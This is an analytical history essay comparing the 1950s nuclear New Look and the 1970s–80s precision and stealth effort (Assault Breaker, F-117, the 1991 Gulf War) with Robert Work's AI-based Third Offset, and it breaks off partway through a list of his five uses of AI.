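# The First and Second Offset Strategies as Precedents for Military AI in the Third Offset

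## What an offset strategy is, and the nuclear New Look of the 1950s

Robert Work, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines could do for the American military what nuclear weapons did in the 1950s and what precision weapons and stealth aircraft did in the 1970s and 1980s. He called each of these efforts an offset strategy, and the AI effort became known as the Third Offset.

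An offset strategy is a long-term plan to make up for an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers, by competing where one's own side is stronger. In the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, the transcript of a public conversation in November 2015, Work said that the United States had never tried to match a great power "tank for tank, ship for ship". He said the purpose of an offset is to deter conventional (non-nuclear) attack, which means persuading an opponent that attacking would fail or do it more harm than good. He also insisted that technology is only part of an offset and that the armed forces have to find new ways of organising and fighting with it.

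Work served 27 years as an artillery officer in the Marine Corps and retired as a colonel in 2001. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Pentagon's history office, describes his career after that. He spent most of the next decade at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, writing about how the United States could keep its technical lead. He became Under Secretary of the Navy in 2009 and head of another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, in 2013. He returned to the Pentagon as Deputy Secretary in May 2014 and left in July 2017. He was later vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence.

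### The problem and the decision of October 1953

The earliest case in Work's sequence is the New Look, President Dwight Eisenhower's defence policy, which became known as the "First Offset" only decades later. The policy was a response to the size of the Soviet Union's conventional ground forces, which Gentile and colleagues put at nearly three times those of the United States and the main allies defending Western Europe. Eisenhower thought that tripling the American contingent would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not, or would not, make up the difference.

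In October 1953 the National Security Council (1953) turned this into policy in a secret paper, NSC 162/2. The Council named two basic problems: meeting the Soviet threat, and doing so without "seriously weakening the U.S. economy". The federal government had run a $9.4 billion deficit in fiscal year 1953, with tax rates already near their Second World War peak, and the Council expected a further $3.8 billion deficit the next year. The Soviet Union was spending about a sixth of its national product on its military and showed no sign of stopping, so Eisenhower wanted a defence that the United States could pay for indefinitely.

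Party politics pushed the same way. *A Case Study of Politics and U.S. Army Doctrine*, from the Association of the United States Army, traces the cuts to Eisenhower's promises to the right wing of the Republican Party that he would reduce the defence budget by 30 percent and take 70 percent of the savings from Army personnel. Although this account comes from the service that lost most, it is a useful reminder that Eisenhower wanted to spend less on defence as well as counter a Soviet advantage, and that nuclear weapons made the lower spending defensible.

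The Council's solution was to emphasize "inflicting massive retaliatory damage by offensive striking power". In wartime, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". Robert Cutler, who briefed the Council on the draft, called this the "normalization of atomic weapons", according to minutes published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Council kept that clause from the public. But the threat of retaliation had to be public to work, and in January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced it in a speech in New York. He promised to protect allies through the "deterrent of massive retaliatory power", as quoted in HISTORY.com's *U.S. announces policy of “massive retaliation” against Communist aggressors* (2009), and the doctrine became known as massive retaliation.

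The Council conceded that NATO's troops could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack and would lose a considerable part of Western Europe at the outset. The troops could still make an attack costly, and their presence tied the United States to the fight. American bombers, many of them flying from bases in allied countries, would then strike the Soviet Union itself. The strategy was meant to deter Soviet leaders, who would foresee all this and decide that Western Europe was not worth the destruction of their own country. It required bombers that could reach their targets, Soviet leaders who believed an American president would send them, and the consent of the allies, who had to supply the bases and most of the ground troops.

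Accounts of the First Offset differ on which nuclear weapons it relied on. Work spoke in 2015 of tactical weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use against troops on a battlefield. Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Technology and the third offset foster innovation for the force*, counts every American nuclear capability of the 1950s, including the long-range bombers aimed at the Soviet Union. O'Hanlon's reading fits NSC 162/2 better. Work's version makes the New Look more similar to the later offsets, because a nuclear artillery shell gives an outnumbered army a better weapon, whereas the threat to destroy Soviet cities substitutes for a larger army.

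### What the United States traded

The Department of Defense's budget tables, the *fy25 Green Book*, and the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) show how the balance of forces changed between 1953, the year of NSC 162/2, and 1960, Eisenhower's last full year as president.

| | 1953 | 1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, active duty | 1,534,000 | 873,000 | down 43% |
| Marine Corps | 249,000 | 171,000 | down 31% |
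| Navy | 794,000 | 617,000 | down 22% |
| Air Force | 978,000 | 815,000 | down 17% |
| Nuclear warheads | 1,169 | 18,638 | about 16 times as many |
| Explosive power of the stockpile, in megatons | 73 | 20,491 | about 280 times as much |
| All federal spending, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 17.3% | down 2.6 points |

The Army shrank by 661,000 soldiers, more than the other services combined, while the Air Force, which would deliver most of the bombs, shrank least. *The “New Look”* in Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that Eisenhower favoured the Air Force's nuclear bomber arm, Strategic Air Command, largely because it cost less than the alternatives. Total federal spending dipped for a few years and by 1957 had passed its 1953 level in cash terms, but it fell as a share of the economy, which made the policy a success on Eisenhower's own terms.

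Using 1953 as the baseline, however, exaggerates how many soldiers nuclear weapons replaced. The United States was fighting in Korea until July of that year and would have sent many of those soldiers home under any policy. Eisenhower's Army of 1960 was almost 50 percent larger than the Army of 1950, which had only 593,000 people before the Korean build-up. Nuclear weapons allowed the United States to avoid keeping a wartime army in peacetime, but these figures do not show that they replaced one.

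Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, considers the number of American warheads arbitrary and blames much of the growth on rivalry among the services, each of which wanted its own nuclear missions. The number was not based on any calculation of what would deter the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had adopted the New Look to save money, but it gave every service a reason to ask for more weapons. In hearings in 1956 and 1957, the Army's research chief, Lieutenant General James Gavin, said the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, 106,000 of them for the battlefield. He estimated that a field army might fire 423 in a single day of intense combat. The Army never got close to 151,000, and the whole American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967.

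### Why the advantage faded

A threat of massive retaliation is believable when the side making it has little to fear in return. The United States was losing that advantage in 1953. In NSC 162/2, the National Security Council forecast "atomic plenty" on both sides, when each could critically damage the other and neither could prevent retaliation. The Council wrote that as general war became more devastating, the threat of it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". A year later Harold Stassen (1954), in *Paper Prepared by the Director of the Foreign Operations Administration (Stassen)*, asked for revisions, in part because new intelligence estimates credited the Soviet bloc with significantly greater nuclear and military capabilities.

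The nuclear threat was out of proportion to small attacks. An American president might conceivably risk Chicago to save West Germany, but few people could imagine one risking it over a border clash or a small island. An opponent who kept his moves small enough could therefore expect no nuclear reply. Admiral Robert Carney, the chief of naval operations, told the Council in January 1955 that it would be unsound to tailor all American forces "to a single concept of warfare". Gentile and colleagues note that allied governments in Europe grew steadily more anxious about a nuclear war to defend them, which would be fought on their own continent.

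The Army tried to adapt by reorganising its combat divisions under its chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor. Each new "Pentomic" division was built around five battle groups that could spread out so that one nuclear strike would not destroy them all. Work would later call this kind of organisational change essential to an offset, but the Pentomic division failed. Officers complained that commanders had too many subordinate units to control and that the doctrine relied on equipment the Army did not yet have. By the early 1960s the Army had gone back to more conventional divisions.

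Before his election in 1960, John F. Kennedy had attacked the New Look, arguing that it left a president little choice between a nuclear strike and doing nothing. In office he adopted flexible response, a policy of keeping enough conventional and nuclear options to answer aggression at any level, and he recalled Taylor from retirement to chair the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Kennedy's criticism was somewhat exaggerated. Eisenhower had found ways of using force below the nuclear threshold, such as supporting coups in Iran and Guatemala, and by early 1955 his administration had begun to write about applying force "selectively and flexibly". But flexibility also let the United States take the small first steps that led to a major war in Vietnam.

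### Did it succeed?

Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, argued against the New Look in October 2014, weeks before the Pentagon announced its new offset effort. He was then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, the think tank Work had just left. In *Superiority at any Price*, Jackson (2014) grants that the policy worked militarily, since the United States used its lead in nuclear technology to reduce its forces and to avoid filling Europe with troops it did not have. He argues that it failed politically because it relied on a lead that others were bound to close, which planners at the time called a "wasting asset".

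In his account, the doctrine did harm in several ways. Some American officials, seeing the lead slip away, argued for striking the Soviet Union or China while the United States was still ahead. Soviet leaders, who had been told that any direct conflict meant massive retaliation, had reason to strike first if they thought war was coming. American nuclear threats encouraged China, and eventually North Korea, to build their own nuclear weapons. The threat was also of little use in real crises. The doctrine did not deter China from attacking islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1955. Eisenhower considered nuclear threats that were out of proportion to the stakes, and China still took the Dachen islands.

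These charges are not equally strong. The "wasting asset" is the hardest to answer, since the Council predicted the problem in the document that created the policy. Norris finds that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance in the arms race, from the hydrogen bomb to greater missile accuracy. The argument about proliferation is weaker. Moscow tested its first bomb in 1949, four years before the New Look, and North Korea's programme came so much later that many other causes intervene. On the islands, a defender of Eisenhower can point out that Taiwan kept Quemoy and Matsu, the larger prizes. Jackson also goes too far in writing that American decision-makers failed to recognise the Soviet incentive to strike first. Eisenhower's advisers saw that danger and accepted it. The Council wrote in 1953 that Soviet leaders "might be tempted into attacking" if they thought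 a surprise strike could destroy the American capacity to retaliate.

One reply to Jackson is that the policy's main purpose was to prevent a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, which never happened, and that the Dachen islands hardly matter by comparison.

But nobody can show that the policy was the reason. When no attack comes, the deterrent may have worked, or no one may have been planning to attack. The Council judged a deliberate Soviet attack unlikely through mid-1955 and gave four reasons: doubtful prospects of victory, the change of leadership after Stalin's death, unrest in Eastern Europe, and the American capacity to retaliate. There is no way to isolate how much the last of these contributed. Gentile and colleagues add that, because the Warsaw Pact never attacked, no one knows whether Western technology would have defeated an invasion either. Events tested massive retaliation only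 in peripheral places, such as the Taiwan Strait, and its record there was poor. In Europe, where it mattered most, the evidence doesn't show whether it succeeded completely or made no difference.

### The New Look as a precedent

The New Look had features that made it easier to carry out than most technology strategies. Government laboratories led the work, and Norris records that Los Alamos and Livermore between them designed every American warhead. The government paid for the research, owned the results and could restrict who else obtained them, though it could not stop Soviet scientists from working out the same things. There was also a single adversary, a point Work stressed when he compared the earlier offsets with his own, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What’s Different This Time* reported. Finally, the planners' problem was simple to state: the other side had about three times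 as many troops, and matching them cost too much.

Even with those conditions in its favour, the advantage lasted only about a decade. Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2 in 1953, and by the early 1960s Kennedy had replaced massive retaliation, although the United States had far more warheads than when the policy began. The Soviet Union still had larger conventional forces in Europe, and once it had also matched the United States in nuclear weapons, the Pentagon looked for a way to offset those forces without relying on nuclear weapons.

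## Precision weapons and stealth, from the 1970s to the 1991 Gulf War

In the early 1970s NATO still planned to use short-range nuclear weapons if its front line broke. But the two sides were now roughly equal in nuclear weapons, so using them could lead to a Soviet strike on American cities. Planners also doubted that European governments would approve nuclear use in time to save the front, according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003). The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, wrote this history for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research that the armed services consider too risky.

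*DARPA Technical Accomplishments* (Van Atta, Reed and Deitchman, 1991), an earlier IDA history, describes how the Soviet army planned to attack in successive waves, or echelons. The first wave would break through NATO's line at a few chosen points, and fresh divisions would then move through the gaps. NATO might stop the first wave and still lose to the second, so it needed a way to destroy tanks far behind the front.

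Aircraft could reach those tanks, but Soviet-made air defences had become very dangerous. In October 1973 Israel, flying some of the best American-made aircraft, lost more than 100 of them in 18 days of war with Egypt and Syria. At that rate NATO's air forces would have lasted only weeks. The United States had bombed North Vietnam through similar defences, but it needed many supporting aircraft to do so. In one 1972 raid on a bridge, 16 fighters carried the bombs and 27 other aircraft jammed, confused or attacked the defences.

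Israel's losses in the 1973 war were a poor predictor of later results. Israel had begun that war with no electronic countermeasures against the SA-6, a new mobile missile (Watts 2007, *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*). In June 1982 it destroyed 19 Syrian missile batteries in one afternoon without losing an aircraft. But American planners in the mid-1970s had only the 1973 result to work from.

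### From a research study to an offset strategy

In 1973 DARPA and the Defense Nuclear Agency set up the Long Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP) to identify technologies that could give a president facing a Soviet attack options other than a large nuclear strike or defeat. In 1975 the study concluded that non-nuclear weapons with "near zero miss" might be feasible and could perform some of the missions planners had assigned to nuclear weapons. A bomb that lands within a few feet of its target needs far less explosive power than a nuclear warhead, whose blast makes up for poor aim.

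The United States already had some precision weapons. Its aircraft dropped more than 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, and Watts reports that 48 percent scored direct hits. Half of the bombs landed within an estimated 10 to 15 feet of the aim point, compared with 500 feet for unguided bombs dropped on heavily defended targets in North Vietnam a few years earlier. But laser-guided bombs needed clear air, and crews in Vietnam used them mostly in daylight. Europe is often cloudy, and a Soviet tank army would bring its own air defences.

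Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, and William Perry, his under secretary for research and engineering, built a policy around precision and called it the offset strategy. Perry described three aims to the Senate in 1978: to see every important target on the battlefield at any time, to hit any target American forces could see, and to destroy any target they could hit. He said the United States could then deter war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile". Robert Work used a very similar phrase in 2015.

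Brown and Perry inherited much of the technology. Malcolm Currie, who ran Pentagon research before Perry, had asked for $4.2 billion for battlefield weapons in fiscal year 1977, almost 40 percent of the research request. Work on stealth had also begun under Currie. Participants told Van Atta and colleagues that the money had been spread over too many projects, and that Perry was good at choosing among them and combining them. Many of the projects existed before Brown and Perry turned them into a strategy, whereas the New Look had begun with a decision by the president and his advisers, and the weapons and budgets followed.

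### Assault Breaker

The most ambitious of these projects was Assault Breaker, DARPA's attempt to destroy the second wave of Soviet tanks without sending aircraft over them. In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar specialist at DARPA, suggested attacking tanks the way air defences attack aircraft, by tracking the target with radar and steering a missile to it. In 1976 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that most of the necessary parts existed but nobody had tried to connect them. DARPA began the programme in 1978.

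The system was supposed to work in four steps:

1. An aircraft flying well behind NATO's own front line would find the tanks with a radar called Pave Mover. The radar could detect moving vehicles and could also make detailed images of the ground.
2. A ground station would combine the radar data with other intelligence and choose a target, quickly enough that the tanks would not have moved far.
3. A missile would fly towards the target, at first using only its own instruments. The radar aircraft would then pick up the missile in flight and correct its course.
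4. The missile would open near the tanks and release submunitions, which are small weapons that search for targets themselves. These would attack the top of a tank, where the armour is thin.

DARPA tried two kinds of submunition. One, from General Dynamics, glided over the ground searching for the heat of a tank's engine and then flew into the tank. The other, Avco's Skeet, fired a metal slug into the tank from about 100 metres above. Weapons like Skeet cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as the gliding kind, but the gliding kind could search an area some 50 times larger.

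Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who approved the programme, worried that the system was "fragile", because it connected many parts that had never worked together in combat. DARPA therefore tested the parts separately before combining them. Both competing missiles were accurate enough. A version of the gliding submunition that used millimetre-wave radar instead of infrared failed, and DARPA dropped it in 1980.

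The final tests took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in late 1982. Several failed. In the last one, five General Dynamics submunitions each hit a different tank, but the tanks were stationary, and a radar on the ground stood in for the airborne Pave Mover. Skeet hit nothing in the final tests. The 2003 history's summary says that an airborne radar guided the missile, but its detailed chapter and the 1991 history both describe the ground-based substitute. The detailed chapter also suggests that aircraft, rather than a missile, dropped the submunitions.

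In 1981 the Pentagon told the Senate that the final test shots would be against moving tanks. DARPA showed that most of the parts worked, but it never tested the whole sequence, from airborne radar to moving tank, in one run. General Donald Keith, the Army's research chief, had warned Congress that engineers still had to shrink the sensor and warhead to fit inside a missile. His caution looks justified, given how long the submunitions took to develop.

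The armed services never adopted the whole system. It would have made the Army dependent on an Air Force radar, and the Air Force would have had to find targets for the Army when it preferred to attack them itself. Long-range missiles also competed for money with the M1 tank and the F-16 fighter. The services developed the parts separately instead:

| Part of Assault Breaker | Programme that followed | What happened to it |
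|---|---|---|
| Pave Mover radar | JSTARS, a radar aircraft based on the Boeing 707 | Two development aircraft flew in the 1991 Gulf War. As of 2003, JSTARS could not correct a missile's course in flight. |
| Missile | ATACMS, an Army ballistic missile | The Army fired 32 in the Gulf War, with warheads for softer targets than tanks. |
| Gliding submunition | BAT, a later tank-hunting submunition for ATACMS | The Army received a few from 2002, and the programme ended in 2003. |
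| Skeet | Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an Air Force cluster bomb | It entered service in the 1990s. |

Skeet was therefore the submunition that reached service in quantity, although it had missed every target in the final tests. Van Atta and colleagues conclude that the technologies took so long to arrive that "they had little influence on the Cold War". This judgement deserves some weight because they were writing for DARPA, which had good reason to want a more favourable conclusion.

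The idea of attacking the second wave had more influence than the hardware. In 1982 the Army adopted AirLand Battle, a doctrine under which commanders would strike enemy forces deep in the rear while fighting those at the front, and take the initiative instead of waiting for the attack. General Donn Starry, who led the Army's doctrine command, had seen studies of how accurately delivered neutron bombs could stop Soviet tanks. He concluded that conventional warheads delivered with the same accuracy might also stop them. AirLand Battle lasted much longer than the Pentomic division of the 1950s, partly because the Army could practise it with the weapons it already had.

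NATO adopted a similar concept, Follow-on Forces Attack, after the Assault Breaker tests encouraged its commander, General Bernard Rogers. Some European officials objected that it would divert money and attention from the front line, that complicated technology would fail in battle, and that they would have to buy that technology from the United States. According to the 1991 history by Van Atta and colleagues, Germany also feared that firing ballistic missiles deep into Soviet-held territory could start a nuclear war on German soil. This objection was serious because non-nuclear weapons were supposed to make nuclear war less likely.

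### Stealth and secrecy

Stealth dealt with the other half of the problem, getting an aircraft through Soviet air defences. In 1974 a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, proposed a combat aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and named the idea "Harvey" after the invisible rabbit in a play. A year later Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, came across a paper by the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that the Soviet Union had published openly in 1966. The paper showed how to calculate the radar reflections from certain shapes, and Overholser realised that a computer could predict the reflection from a whole aircraft built from those shapes.

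Lockheed built two small test aircraft under the name Have Blue. Both crashed, but by then they had shown that the design worked. The Air Force was not enthusiastic about a slow aircraft that manoeuvred badly and could fly missions only at night, and it agreed to help only if the money did not come from the F-16 budget. Perry then ordered a full-size version, the F-117, and aimed to have it in service within four years. He chaired a review every two months and made the decisions himself. Lockheed delivered the first F-117 in 1981, and the Air Force had 59 by 1990.

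Stealth research was already public knowledge, so Perry left the research programme in the open but kept the aircraft secret. Only special subcommittees of Congress oversaw the secret work. A separate research effort to find ways to defeat stealth helped make up for the lack of outside criticism. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988, and no enemy shot one down until 1999, over Serbia.

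Secrecy gave Soviet engineers less time to develop countermeasures, but it also limited deterrence, because a weapon cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it. Brown reduced this problem in 1980 by announcing a U.S. breakthrough in stealth without revealing the aircraft, which gave Soviet leaders reason to worry.

The F-117 also had practical advantages over Assault Breaker. It belonged to one service, one company built it, and it did a job that existing aircraft did badly. Assault Breaker needed two services and several companies to cooperate. Perry had also left office by the time of its final tests.

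### Ogarkov, Marshall and the "revolution"

Soviet military thinkers took the combination of sensors and precision weapons more seriously than the American services did. The best known was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. These thinkers wrote about a "military-technical revolution" and expected "reconnaissance-strike complexes" that would connect long-range sensors, automated command and guided weapons. The complexes closely resembled Assault Breaker as DARPA had imagined it. By the early 1980s, Watts writes, the Soviet thinkers had concluded that such systems could approach nuclear weapons in destructive power.

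These writings are the best evidence that the offset strategy affected Soviet thinking before most of the weapons existed. They do not prove that it deterred an attack because, as with the New Look, there may have been none planned. Ogarkov also wanted more investment in Soviet military technology, so he had a reason to emphasise the American lead.

Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition. He took up the Soviet argument in the late 1980s, and a 1992 assessment from his office started a wide American debate about a "revolution in military affairs". Marshall preferred this term because he thought new ways of organising and fighting would matter more than the technology. Robert Work made the same point about offset strategies two decades later.

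Watts is unsure that "revolution" is the right word. Germany and the United States both sank ships with guided weapons in 1943, and a change that takes six decades could just as well be called evolution. He also finds that the Air Force did not fully embrace guided bombs until 1991, almost twenty years after they had proved effective in Vietnam. His doubts make it harder to treat the 1970s as a separate offset with a clear beginning. Watts credits most of the report's main conclusions to discussions with Work, his colleague at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in 2006.

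### Did the Gulf War vindicate the strategy?

In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with about five weeks of bombing followed by 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world by some counts, and much of its equipment was Soviet. About 240 of the coalition's nearly 800,000 troops were killed in action.

Perry, by then out of government, argued in *Foreign Affairs* later that year that the war had shown a revolutionary advance in military capability. He credited the systems he had backed in the 1970s: sensors, stealth and other means of defeating air defences, and precision guidance. He thought they would also strengthen deterrence, since an opponent would find a threat to use them more believable than a nuclear threat. This addressed the main weakness of massive retaliation. DARPA made a similar claim for its own work, listing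 the F-117 and JSTARS among the war's revolutionary capabilities.

Good evidence supports part of this. F-117s attacked some of the most heavily defended targets in Iraq, and none was lost. The two JSTARS aircraft flew 49 missions, although the system was still in development. During the battle for the Saudi town of Khafji, they detected 80 Iraqi vehicles on their way to join the fighting, and other aircraft stopped them. Perry had wanted to stop the second wave of Soviet tanks in the same way, but with missiles instead of aircraft.

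The US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, was more sceptical in its 1997 evaluation of the air campaign. Guided weapons made up about 8 percent of the munitions by tonnage but 84 percent of the cost. The Pentagon had reported that 80 percent of the bombs dropped by F-117s hit their targets, but the auditors, using the available records, put the figure between 41 and 60 percent. They also rejected the idea that one bomb had been enough for one target. On average, the coalition dropped about 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed.

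Even the lower figures are very good by historical standards, but they are close to the 48 percent direct-hit rate that Watts reports for laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different kinds of targets and different ways of counting. It still suggests that the F-117's bombs were not much more accurate than those of 1972, and that its main contribution was getting through the defences at night with little risk.

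Stephen Biddle, a political scientist then at IDA, questioned Perry's explanation more directly in *International Security* in 1996. Thousands of Iraqi armoured vehicles survived the bombing, and some of the best Iraqi units stood and fought, yet the coalition lost very few people. Biddle argued that neither technology alone nor the poor quality of the Iraqi army could explain this. In his view, American weapons were so deadly because the Iraqis made mistakes, such as hiding tanks behind piles of loose sand that did not stop shells and failing to post lookouts. In computer simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis avoided these mistakes or the Americans lost some of their technical advantages.

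The weapons used in that battle also support Biddle's point. American tank crews won with thermal sights and unguided shells, neither of which had much to do with Assault Breaker or stealth. Watts found that American tank units still relied on unguided shells in 2007.

In a 1997 reply in the same journal, Thomas Mahnken and Watts argued that Biddle had paid too little attention to how weeks of bombing affected Iraqi morale, and that a simulation of one battle could not explain a whole war. They were right that many Iraqi soldiers deserted or surrendered before the ground war reached them, which a count of surviving tanks does not capture. But most of the bombs that fell on those soldiers were unguided, so the effect on morale does not show that precision won the war. Biddle's conclusion that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects fits the evidence better than Perry's emphasis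 on technology, and is closer to Marshall's view. China's military also studied the war closely.

Iraq was also a much easier opponent than the one the strategy was meant for. The coalition had more than five months to prepare and fought in open desert, where tanks have few places to hide. A Soviet army in Germany would have had forests, towns and cloud for cover, and would have tried to shoot down the radar aircraft. NATO studies had already raised doubts about whether those aircraft would survive. Even in the desert, the coalition's aircraft failed to find Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers despite a huge number of flights.

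The conventional forces of the 1970s and 1980s also never had to deter the Soviet Union alone. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe throughout the period, and NATO never gave up the option of using them first. Brown and Perry wanted to reduce NATO's dependence on nuclear weapons, but any Soviet leader considering an invasion still had to take both nuclear and conventional weapons into account. If precision weapons had failed against the second wave of tanks, NATO could have fallen back on the nuclear threat. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them for it, so the 1991 war could not show how the strategy would have worked against a nuclear power.

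## How Robert Work made AI the third in a sequence

For about two decades after the Gulf War, the United States was almost the only country that could fight a large war with guided weapons. Robert Work thought this period was ending. In January 2014, while he was running the Center for a New American Security, he and his colleague Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. They wrote that the United States had enjoyed "a virtual monopoly" in guided munitions and battle networks, which link sensors, command posts and weapons so that one unit can strike a target another has found. Work and Brimley expected unmanned and autonomous machines to dominate the next kind of warfare, and civilian companies to develop much of the technology.

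The title echoes "20XX", a series of war games from the late 1990s. According to Gentile and colleagues, the designers modelled the opponent on a rising China, gave it weapons to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance, and used unmanned vehicles heavily. Work's interest in robots and China therefore predated the idea of a third offset.

### How the offset label arrived

Work took the term "offset strategy" from Paul Kaminski, who had been William Perry's special assistant in the 1970s and had a leading role in developing stealth. In a talk posted on YouTube on 22 January 2014, Kaminski said that the United States had used an offset strategy twice, with nuclear weapons in the early 1950s and with better conventional technology from the mid-1970s. He did not call them the first and second. Work watched the video, spoke to Kaminski and decided that this history was the "hook" he needed.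 He also consulted Perry and Andrew Marshall, who shared his fear that the United States would soon lose its technical lead. These advisers knew a great deal about the 1970s, but Perry and Kaminski were not neutral judges of whether their own strategy had worked.

Work has also traced his thinking to 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, set up the Strategic Capabilities Office to find new uses for weapons the Pentagon already had. The two accounts are compatible because the worry about China came first, and Work then used Kaminski's history to explain it to other people.

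The 1970s appealed to Work because the American military had just left Vietnam and found that it had missed a generation of new equipment. He saw a parallel with 2014, after more than a decade of war in Afghanistan and Iraq. His aide Greg Grant told Gentile and colleagues that Work also learned from Perry that senior leaders had to push the change themselves, and that they should begin with small successes, because the armed services had already committed their money to other programmes.

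On 15 November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the Secretary of Defense, signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and put Work in charge of it. In a speech the same day, Hagel said he expected it to become a "game-changing third 'offset' strategy". The Pentagon had not yet settled on the technology. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) lists the technologies he hoped to use, which included robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing, but not AI.

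The name caught on at once. Two days later FitzGerald and Brimley, in *Press Note* (2014), described the initiative as "commonly known as the 'third offset strategy'", and disclosed that Work had headed their think tank. Work later told Gentile and colleagues that he might have done better to keep the official name, which would have provoked less resistance. Many officials thought they had already heard the same ideas in the "revolution in military affairs" of the 1990s and the "transformation" programmes that followed.

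Hagel also revived the LRRDPP, the 1970s study that had recommended precision weapons. Steve Welby, a Pentagon research official, led the new version. His team looked 20 years or more ahead and studied how the United States could fight a great power that had just as many guided weapons and was fighting near its own territory. Most of the team's work is classified.

In 1973, industry experts ran the panels of the original study, which took 18 months in all. The revival could not do the same. In the Department of Defense transcript of November 2015, Work said that federal rules on advisory committees now prevented this, because approving one person would take 19 months and the meetings would then have to be public.

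### Work's argument

Work never set out his case as a formal argument, but his speeches and interviews from 2015 to 2017 depend on four premises:

1. The United States has used offset strategies against a great power twice, and they worked.
2. China and Russia have nearly caught up with the United States in guided munitions and battle networks.
3. AI and autonomy will improve every part of a battle network.
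4. The United States can field such a network first.

If all four are true, the United States can restore its advantage by building AI into its battle networks, and so deter China and Russia from starting a conventional war.

Work was most confident about the history, saying in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), "We've done this twice before. We know it works." He named a technology that drove each earlier offset: the miniaturisation of nuclear weapons in the 1950s and the digital microprocessor in the 1970s. AI and autonomy would drive the third. This made the sequence look very regular, although it left out the long-range bombers on which the New Look mostly relied.

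Work drew some of his evidence that rivals were catching up from wars under way at the time. Russia was firing long-range missiles into Syria from ships, submarines and bombers. In eastern Ukraine, commanders reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes after they used their radios. Gentile and colleagues call Russian and Chinese parity a perception among American planners, and they do not examine whether intelligence assessments supported it.

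Work told Eliason, in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), that he wanted to offset three things. Most American forces are based at home, so an opponent fighting near its own borders would begin a war with more forces in place. China and Russia had battle networks that could fire guided weapons as far as American ones. They had also spent heavily on breaking American networks through cyberattacks, jamming and attacks on satellites. The Pentagon calls this combination anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of long-range missiles, air defences and sensors to keep an opponent's forces out of a region.

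In 1953 and the 1970s, the United States was mainly trying to make up for Soviet numbers, but by 2014 it was trying to make up for distance and the loss of its own technical lead. European-Security's *Deputy Secretary* (2016) reports Work as saying that offsets happen when competitors reach parity in some critical military area. That fits the 1970s but not 1953, when the United States was still far ahead in nuclear weapons.

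Work expected any lead in AI to be short. He told Eliason that the United States would not get the 30 to 40 year lead it had in stealth and precision weapons, because commercial companies were developing AI and rivals could follow quickly. He was relaxed about this in 2015, saying that the United States was "in pretty good shape" as long as others were following. He also thought, without offering evidence, that authoritarian rivals would have to change their armed forces and eventually their societies to copy the new way of fighting, and that this would make war less likely.

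### The autonomy study

Work's case for AI relied heavily on the Defense Science Board, the advisory panel that had encouraged Assault Breaker in 1976. The Board concluded that autonomous systems could help with many of the military's operational problems, and it also examined how the Pentagon could adopt them faster. Among other things, it recommended that the Pentagon work more with researchers outside the usual defence community. Summarising the Board's advice, Work told Eliason that the way to offset a rival's battle network was to "inject" AI and autonomous systems into one's own.

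Gentile and colleagues describe the influence of the Board's study in their account of June to November 2014, but they also give June 2016 as its publication date. Grant told Manea, in *Interview with Greg Grant* (2025), that the Board did the work in the summer of 2015, and Work was already citing it that November. The study therefore could not have influenced Hagel's speech in November 2014, but it gave Work expert support for a technology he had favoured since *20YY*.

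According to Work, every member of the study believed AI and autonomy had reached an "inflection point", but said they could not prove it. They were right about the technology, which has advanced enormously since. But the planners of the 1970s had better evidence, because American aircraft had already dropped thousands of laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. In 2015 nobody had comparable evidence of what AI would do in battle.

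### Five ways to use AI

Work divided the use of AI in a battle network into five elements:

- Learning machines would react to attacks that develop too fast for people. Work's example was a missile arriving at Mach 6, six times the speed of sound.
- Human-machine collaboration means that a computer helps a person decide. The F-35 fighter collects and analyses data from its sensors and displays the results inside the pilot's helmet.
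- Assisted human operations give individual soldiers technical help, such as wearable electronics or an exoskeleton that supports the body.
- Human-machine combat teaming puts people and unmanned machines into the same operation. Work pointed to the American counter-terrorism network, in which special forces worked with drones and computers.
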